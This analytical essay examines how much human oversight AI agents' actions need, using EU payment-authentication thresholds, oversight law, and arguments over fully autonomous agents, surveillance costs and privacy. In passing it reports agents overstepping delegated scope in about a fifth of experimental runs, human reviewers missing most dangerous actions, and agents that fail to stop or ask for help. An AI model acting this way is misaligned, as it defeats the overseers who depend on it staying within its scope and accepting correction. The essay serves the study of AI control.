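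In one proposed test, called an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts its tasks alone. If its success rate is too low, the tester repeats the tasks, giving the agent a little more help each time, until it reaches the required rate. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed, so an agent that succeeds alone is at level 5.

This test may not distinguish needing help from asking for it. Suppose an agent makes so many mistakes that it reaches the required rate only when a collaborator shares the work. The test would place it at level 2, which sounds safe, but if the agent never asks for help in ordinary use, it will make those mistakes alone. An issuer should therefore also test whether the agent stops when it is supposed to.

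A level also isn't a measure of risk. The essay argues that a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do so carry similar risks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps companies sort the agents they build, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. That is a reasonable starting point, but a level 5 agent confined to a test environment can do less harm than a level 4 agent with access to a bank account.

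Assigning levels to actions instead of agents would help. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) moves in this direction by separating whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may do so. At one level, the agent can only propose an action, perhaps within a value limit. At the next, it can act once a person or an equivalent external check approves, and at a higher level it can act alone within set bounds. The studio could use a similar scheme to let its agent pay known suppliers without approval, require approval for payments to new ones, and let it only suggest deletions.

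### A payment limit tied to measured fraud

EU payment rules contain the best worked example of an oversight threshold that changes with measured error. For online payments, the customer's payment provider, such as a bank or card company, must normally perform strong customer authentication. The customer proves their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a fingerprint, and the proof is valid only for a specific amount and payee. If a studio's agent starts the payment, authentication can serve as the owner's prior approval, unless the owner has given the agent everything it needs to authenticate.

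The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out when payment providers may skip authentication. The simplest exemption covers online payments of up to €30. Because someone could otherwise make many small payments without authenticating, the exemption ends when payments since the last authentication total more than €100 or number more than five, depending on which test the provider uses. Providers may also skip authentication for payments to payees on a customer's trusted list, but the customer has to authenticate any change to the list.

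For larger payments, the limit depends on the provider's fraud rate, which is the value of its fraudulent or unauthorised online payments divided by the value of all its online payments of the same type.

| Largest payment without authentication | Highest fraud rate allowed, cards | Highest fraud rate allowed, bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

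According to the European Banking Authority, a provider with a card fraud rate of 0.06% or less may skip customer authentication on card payments of up to €250. The provider's software must still analyse each payment as it happens and find no warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware or a known fraud pattern.

The table roughly follows the break-even rule. At the highest fraud rate allowed for each amount, the expected loss on a card payment is 13 cents at €100, 15 cents at €250 and 5 cents at €500. Keeping the loss at 13 cents for €500 payments would mean allowing a fraud rate of 0.026% instead of 0.01%. The extra caution may be wise, since a thief who knows the limit will try to steal just under it.

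The rules include authenticated payments in a provider's fraud rate, which can hide a high rate among exempt payments. Suppose 90% of a provider's card payments by value are authenticated, with a fraud rate of 0.01%, and the other 10% are exempt, with a rate of 1%. The overall rate is 0.109%, so the provider may still exempt payments of up to €100, even though it loses €1 on average for each exempt €100 payment. Providers have to record fraud separately for each exemption, so a regulator can find the problem, but the limit doesn't depend on those separate figures.

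A few frauds can disqualify a small provider from the €500 limit. One that handles €10 million of card payments in a quarter can have only €1,000 of fraud, so three €400 frauds would put it over. The same frauds would barely change the fraud rate of a provider a thousand times larger.

A provider must tell its regulator immediately if its fraud rate exceeds the allowed rate, but it loses the exemption only after two consecutive quarters above it. It can use the exemption again once it has shown the regulator evidence of one quarter at or below the allowed rate. The EBA confirms that only the provider using the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate, so a shop's payment company doesn't have to know the rate at the customer's bank.

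The 2018 table still applies, but the law around it is changing. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reported that the Council adopted a new payments regulation and directive on October 29 by 27 votes to 0, while the Parliament's website still listed the Council's position as awaited. The regulation will take effect in stages between 18 and 21 months after its official publication, which means mid-2028 at the earliest, according to *Ue*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. PwC (2026) notes that the regulation will govern strong customer authentication and that most of the detailed standards, which could change the table, are due 12 to 18 months after it enters into force.

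There is some evidence that authentication reduces fraud. Europe's banking authority and central bank reported in 2024 that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the law may not require authentication. But payments across that border differ in other ways too, and the comparison doesn't show whether the sliding limits work better than a single fixed one would. To find out, researchers would need to compare fraud on similar payments just above and just below a provider's limit.

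### One purchase under each scheme

Suppose the studio is in the EU, and its agent is about to spend €180 by card on a non-refundable photo licence from a shop it has never used.

| Scheme | Who has to check the purchase | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Nobody | If the agent were high-risk, its provider would have to make oversight possible but could choose the form |
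| IMDA's framework | A person approves it, if the studio follows the suggested list | The studio can set a purchase limit above €180 |
| Laws on automated decisions | Nobody | The answer would change if the decision significantly affected a person |
| Five user roles | The user, at levels 1 and 2 | At level 4, it depends on whether the user listed purchases for approval |
| EU payment rules | The provider's software, and the customer too if the card fraud rate is above 0.06% | A warning sign would require authentication at any fraud rate |

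At a 5% chance of error, the expected loss is €9. A review is worthwhile if it costs €1 and catches half of the errors, so following IMDA's list is the right choice here. A payment provider with a low fraud rate could reasonably let the same purchase through, because it is checking only for fraud. Its fraud rate doesn't show whether the agent chose the wrong licence or whether the studio needed one at all.

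The studio could adapt the payment rules by using its agent's error rate in place of the fraud rate. With a break-even point of €2, it could allow purchases of up to €100 without review at an error rate of 2%, and up to €1,000 at 0.2%. Showing that the rate is as low as 0.2% would take about 1,500 purchases without an error, assuming the reviewer noticed every error, so a small studio might have to pool its records with other users of the same agent.

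### Which rules can follow the cost of checking

Payment limits can rise when monitoring gets cheaper, without new legislation. If fraud detection software gets cheaper and a provider uses more of it, the provider's card fraud rate might fall from 0.08% to 0.05%, which would raise its limit from €100 to €250. Fewer payments would then need the customer's attention, much as a better classifier leaves fewer actions worth sending to a person. The allowed fraud rates are harder to change. The regulation required the EBA to review them by March 2021, but the 2018 figures are still in use.

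IMDA's framework can respond even faster, because each deployer sets its own rules. Dayos plans to reconsider its ban on third-tier actions as automated verification and anomaly detection improve. But a deployer could just as easily loosen its rules because reviews had become annoying, and a voluntary framework would not prevent that. With autonomy certificates, a developer could apply for a higher level without a new law, but it would have to convince an independent issuer.

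Article 14 allows flexibility in the form of oversight but not in which systems it covers. The European Commission can change the list of high-risk uses without a full new law, but it must base changes on the risk of a use rather than the cost of checking it. Within the covered areas, cheaper monitoring could make the rule stricter in practice, because a provider would find it hard to argue that a safeguard is disproportionate when it costs almost nothing.

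Article 14 and the laws on automated decisions also require human involvement, so a cheap automated check can assist a reviewer but can't legally replace one. The cost of complying with these laws will therefore follow wages more closely than token prices. The payment rules avoid this by setting a result and letting providers decide how to achieve it, but that works only because providers see enough fraud every quarter to calculate a rate. If an action might cause one disaster in ten years, a regulator could see none in forty quarters and still not know whether the limit was safe.

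## Arguments for lines that do not move with cost

Article 14 and the laws on automated decisions keep a person involved even when software could do the checking for much less. This looks like a mistake under the break-even rule, by which a deployer should drop any check that costs more than the harm it prevents. Defenders of fixed lines think the rule is incomplete. Some would keep certain actions under human control whatever the cost, and others would limit monitoring however cheap it becomes.

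Two cases help test their arguments. In one, an electricity company's agent operates switches on a local grid and could cut off a hospital's power. In the other, an assistant reads its user's private messages to arrange appointments and draft replies.

### When nobody knows the loss or the probability

The argument from catastrophic harm goes like this:

1. The break-even rule multiplies the probability of harm by the loss, so it needs a usable estimate of each.
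2. For a catastrophe, no record is long enough to supply the probability, and people disagree about how to value the loss.
3. A deployer can therefore get almost any answer by picking figures from the plausible range.
4. Wrongly keeping a check wastes money, but wrongly dropping one can do harm that nobody can undo.
5. Such actions should therefore stay supervised, whatever supervision costs.

Suppose the chance that a switching action wrongly cuts off the hospital is somewhere between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. The loss might be $1 million if the backup generators start, or $1 billion if they fail and patients die. The expected loss per action is then anywhere from 1 cent to $100,000. A $1 review that catches half of the bad actions breaks even when the expected loss is $2, so this estimate can't show whether the review is worth paying for. A company with overworked engineers also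 has a reason to prefer the low figures, because they would justify skipping the review.

The company can decide without a probability by comparing the worst mistake each choice could lead to. If it reviews an action and the risk was negligible, it wastes $1. If it skips the review and the risk was at the top of the range, it loses almost $50,000 that the review would have saved. Under a rule called minimax regret, the company chooses the option with the smaller worst mistake, which here is the review. This rule is far more cautious than the break-even rule, but its answer still changes with cost. Once a review costs more than $25,000, skipping it becomes the option with the smaller worst mistake.

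A line that holds at any price needs a third option, which is to keep the agent from acting. The break-even rule assumes the agent will act and compares only checked and unchecked actions. The company could instead let the agent operate the hospital's switch only under supervision. If supervision becomes too expensive, the company then stops using the agent for that task rather than letting it act unchecked.

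The usual reply is that a fixed line still puts a price on preventing harm, but leaves it unstated. Suppose an engineer spends 20 minutes reviewing each of 10,000 switching actions a year, at $1.50 a minute, for a total of $300,000 a year. If 1 in 10 million actions would wrongly cut off the hospital and the engineer catches half of those, the reviews prevent one outage every 2,000 years on average, at a cost of $600 million. The US Department of Transportation, which has to choose between safety projects, valued a prevented death at $13.2 million in 2023. By that standard, the reviews are worth their cost only if an outage would kill about 45 people or more. Perhaps it would, but another backup generator might save more lives for less money, and a company that refuses to name a price can't make the comparison.

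The line can also fail because the person enforcing it misses a dangerous action. An engineer who approves 10,000 actions a year will probably never see one that would cut off the hospital, and people are worst at noticing dangers that almost never appear. If the engineer catches only 5% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, 95% of the risk remains. The company may also have decided against a mechanical lock because it thought the approvals were enough.

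Both replies weaken the case for compulsory approval more than the case for fixed lines in general. A lock that keeps the agent away from the hospital's switch works as well after 10,000 harmless actions as it did on the first day, and it costs about the same however many actions the agent takes. The lock still has an implicit price, but probably a much lower one than compulsory approval.

A fixed line should not cover every power cut. A circuit breaker cuts the power in a fraction of a second without anyone's approval, and waiting for a person could let a fire start. People accept this because the breaker does one thing, under conditions that engineers can test in advance. The argument for a fixed line applies to an agent that nobody can test as thoroughly.

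### Somebody who answers for the decision

If agents became reliable enough, the argument from catastrophe would be much weaker, but the argument from accountability would still hold because it applies even to an agent that never makes a mistake.

One argument is that people who lose a job, a benefit or their freedom because of a decision are owed an explanation and a chance to object to somebody who can change the outcome. Software can produce an explanation, but it can't take the blame or owe anyone a remedy. If software makes the decision, its developer, its deployer and its user can each blame one of the others. On this view, a person has to answer for certain decisions, even when software would decide more cheaply and more accurately.

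Pope Leo XIV (2026) defended this view in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists and other experts on October 30, arguing that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force should never escape human control. The English version quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* describes this control as "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". He also argued that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing a faceless entity. He urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the states agreed to start drafting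 rules but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

EU law contains a milder version of the same idea. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation limits fully automated decisions, with exceptions for those that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. The cost of having a human decide is not one of the exceptions. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A lender therefore can't remove the protection just by having an employee pass the score along.

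Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, tries to build fixed limits into the agent's own behaviour. It is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft bans certain actions outright, and Microsoft has asked for feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

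A model that followed this code would never sacrifice human control to finish a task. But accountability requires more than the power to stop an agent. If an agent wrongly refused a thousand loans, somebody could switch it off, and the applicants might still have nobody to appeal to. Microsoft can also rewrite its code of conduct, so the line stays fixed only as long as the company chooses to keep it.

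The best reply to the accountability argument is that compulsory human oversight can undermine the accountability it is supposed to provide. Green (2021), a public policy scholar, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. One reason, he says in a comment quoted in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), is that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule. He also argues that the policies make faulty or controversial systems look legitimate because a person is officially in charge, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm these systems cause.

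Suppose a benefits official has to confirm 240 refusals in an eight-hour day. That leaves two minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read the file. The official's name is on every refusal, and an applicant who complains will learn that a person made the decision. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The agency has paid for someone who can be blamed for the decision but had no time to consider the applicant's case.

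The experiments on reviewers strongly support Green's claim that people oversee software badly. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the requirement. Some would have dropped the algorithm, but others would have used it with no person involved.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. This would make the people who choose the system accountable for it. Leo XIV ended his address with a similar call for shared standards, independent supervision and clear ways to examine decisions, challenge them and repair any harm.

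The accountability argument supports a fixed requirement that somebody with real authority answers for every grave decision, but it doesn't require a person to approve each one. For a refused loan, a right to contest may be enough, since the bank can still grant the loan. A person killed by a weapon can't appeal, so holding an institution accountable afterwards can't replace human control beforehand.

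### Whether to develop fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) would draw the line before anyone deploys an agent. It sorts agents into five levels. At the first, the model has no influence on what the program does next. At the second it chooses between paths, at the third it picks which tools to use, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the later paper arguing that oversight degrades the overseer.

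Their argument has four steps:

1. The more control people hand to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. An agent that can write and run its own code beyond set limits could override human control, which makes the worst harms possible.
3. Agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.
4. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

To support the first step, they judged how each of 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, changes as autonomy rises. They found only growing risks for privacy, safety and security, but both growing benefits and growing risks for efficiency and assistiveness. They based these judgements on earlier research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, and did not measure how much the risks rise. The risks do seem to rise with autonomy, but they could still be worth taking if the benefits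 rose faster. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that the final move to full autonomy has no clear benefit.

They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is a good example of why people should control nuclear weapons, but those people might have believed the faulty display if they had seen nothing else. A reviewer looking at an agent's permission prompt usually has no independent evidence to compare it with.

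A bigger problem is that the paper defines full autonomy in two different ways. In the main text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". In the table of levels, it only has to create and run new code, which Claude Code and Codex routinely do. The table's definition would rule out some of the most useful agents now available, even inside a sandbox, while the main text's definition would allow them as long as the sandbox held.

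Mitchell and colleagues argue that even artificial general intelligence should stay under some human control. They are responding to supporters of full autonomy, who argue that it could teach us about human intelligence or make up for human errors, and that artificial general intelligence, which some of them expect to be fully autonomous, could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) agrees with Mitchell and colleagues. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) defends a weaker position, that full autonomy in complex real-world settings is premature "at this stage of development". On that view, the line could move as agents become more reliable, but not simply because supervision becomes more expensive.

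Pattison, Boulos and colleagues respond in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) that an agent can do a lot by itself and still act under a person's authority. They argue that users should normally be able to send an authenticated agent to any online service they may access themselves. The agent would carry credentials, work within the scope the user had delegated, and owe duties to the user. Websites could restrict it only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means available.

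This is a good answer to the fear that agents will act for nobody, but a weaker one to the fear that they will exceed their instructions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents with a clear principal and a limited task still overstepped in 19.2% of runs, so a delegated scope protects people only if something enforces it.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of open-source software projects' AI policies, found that some projects accept contributions written with AI but refuse those from fully autonomous agents. Projects with this rule include llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, and DSPy, a tool for building software on top of them. By contrast, at least one project has removed its ban on AI-generated contributions and added instructions for coding agents.

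These bans depend partly on how much work it takes to review contributions, even though they look like fixed lines. The study lists them among the measures that projects take against "AI slop", low-quality AI-generated work that somebody has to read and reject. If projects could sort good contributions from bad ones with little effort, many would have less reason to refuse agents. According to the study, policies are likely to become less restrictive as the tools improve.

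Taken literally, "some level of human control" is also a modest requirement. An agent could take 10,000 unchecked actions and still meet it, as long as somebody could stop the agent and the agent could not remove that ability. This is probably the most defensible version of the line. The cost of review can then determine how many actions a person checks, but not whether somebody can stop the agent.

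### Watching an agent also means watching its user

A steep fall in the cost of watching people can itself be a reason for new limits on monitoring, to protect privacy, even though lower costs normally justify more supervision.

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) develops the argument from United States v. Jones, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices considered this a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable government searches. Five of them objected to the long tracking itself as well as the attachment of the device. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that following a car for four weeks used to take so many officers that police rarely did it.

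Bankston and Soltani estimated what it would cost federal agents to track somebody around the clock by different methods.

| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covertly | $184,800 | $275.00 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS device | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $30 | $0.04 |

They reason that the expense of older surveillance protected people much as a law would, because police could follow only a few suspects at a time. GPS removed that protection without any public decision to give it up, so the law should replace it. They suggest a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one, or less. Tracking a suspect with a beeper passes this test because it costs a little over a third as much as following them with five cars. GPS tracking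 fails because it is almost 300 times cheaper than using a beeper. These results match how the Court had treated the two devices.

The change in scale may matter even more than the price. When the Court decided Jones, the FBI had 3,000 GPS devices in use. Covertly following 3,000 people with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the FBI employed in 2013.

Bankston and Soltani admit that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary and say that cost need not be the only factor. The Supreme Court has not adopted the threshold. When the Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of phone location records, it noted how cheap such tracking was but set no cost ratio.

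They also limited the argument to location tracking and left out the cost of reviewing the data. For agent logs, review is the expensive part, since the software produces the record anyway. If an assistant takes 100 actions a day for 250 days, having a person spend a minute on each would cost $19,500 a year. An automated check at a third of a cent per action would cost about $83. By the tenfold rule, that drop is easily large enough to call for new limits. A log of private messages also reveals more than a car's location does.

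The legal argument applies less easily to agents. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, whereas an employer or a software company usually runs the check on an agent, and the user may even have asked for it. Almost any program that replaces a human reader will also be more than ten times cheaper, including one that users run on their own computers to stop an agent from leaking their messages. The cost ratio is therefore a useful warning that an old protection has gone, but a poor test of which monitoring to forbid. Even after Jones, the FBI could keep using its GPS devices if it got warrants for them, though it had to switch off the rest.

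A defender of the break-even rule can reply that privacy is simply another cost. If each check does v worth of harm to the user's privacy, then without false alarms it is worthwhile when

p·q·L > c + v

Suppose the user would pay $1 to keep a stranger from reading a message. A reviewer who catches half of the assistant's mistakes is worth using only when the expected loss is above $2, even if the reviewer works for free. The user might pay close to nothing to keep a program on their own device from reading the same message. On this view, privacy sets a minimum for the break-even point but doesn't require an absolute rule.

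The reply is sound if whoever decides on the monitoring counts v honestly, but an employer has little reason to, because the loss of privacy falls on the employee. Adding up the harm of each check separately also underestimates the total, because a year of messages can reveal an illness, a relationship and a job search even if a single message, such as one about a doctor's appointment, reveals little.

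A real benefit also doesn't settle whether monitoring is justified. The Cato Institute, arguing against widespread street cameras, imagines pointing one at the house of a writer who defends them. The camera would discourage burglars, but it would also let officials record the deliveries to his porch, his dog walks and when his children leave for school.

A fixed limit can cap the amount of monitoring. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes this for the police, who could carry out only a set number of searches and seizures in a given period. An employer could similarly let reviewers open only 50 private log entries a month. The cap would not rise if reading entries became cheaper, and reviewers would have a reason to save their 50 for serious suspicions.

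### The hospital's power

Catastrophic harm is the best reason for a fixed line here. The company can't estimate the risk well enough to price it, and patients would be harmed if it got the estimate wrong. The safest line is a physical one that keeps the hospital's switch off the agent's network. After a storm, the agent could still propose a switching plan for an engineer to check and carry out. Conventional circuit breakers would still work without approval.

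Accountability requires a senior person to answer for what the agent can reach, because a night-shift engineer approving dozens of requests has too little control to deserve the blame. Mitchell and colleagues' concern about code that agents write themselves is another reason to disconnect the switch instead of telling the agent to leave it alone, since such code might reach the switch in a way the developers hadn't foreseen. Privacy is a minor issue because records of switching actions contain little about anyone's private life, so the company can keep all of them and have software check each one.

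The cost of review still matters for the rest of the network. If a switching error would leave a car park dark for ten minutes, the company can use the ordinary break-even rule.

### The private messages

The assistant is a harder case. Nobody can take back a leaked message, but for most users the harm would be embarrassment. For somebody hiding from a violent partner, a leaked address could be fatal, and the company that runs the assistant usually won't know which users are in that position. That supports a fixed rule against sending an address or a medical detail to a new recipient without the user's approval. The user knows the facts and has a strong reason to read the request.

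A ban on fully autonomous agents would do little to prevent leaks of private information. An assistant that cannot write code falls below Mitchell and colleagues' top level of autonomy, but it can still forward a private conversation. They themselves warn that an agent with access to phone conversations and social media could publish intimate information. The risk depends more on what the assistant can read and where it can send it than on whether it can write code.

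Accountability is fairly simple while the assistant only books appointments, because the user chose it and can correct it. But the people who wrote to the user never agreed to let an assistant, or a reviewer of its logs, read their messages. If the assistant's provider stores full copies for safety checks, those people lose privacy along with the user.

The provider can reduce this exposure by checking what leaves the account and ignoring most of what the assistant reads. But some leaks can be caught only by a checker that knows where the information came from. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a file for an auditor looked harmless until the reviewer learned that it contained raw invoice rows. A program on the user's device could trace a sentence to a private message and block the sentence without showing the message to anyone else. As that program gets cheaper to run, it can check every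 outgoing message. The provider's staff should still need the user's permission before they open the log.
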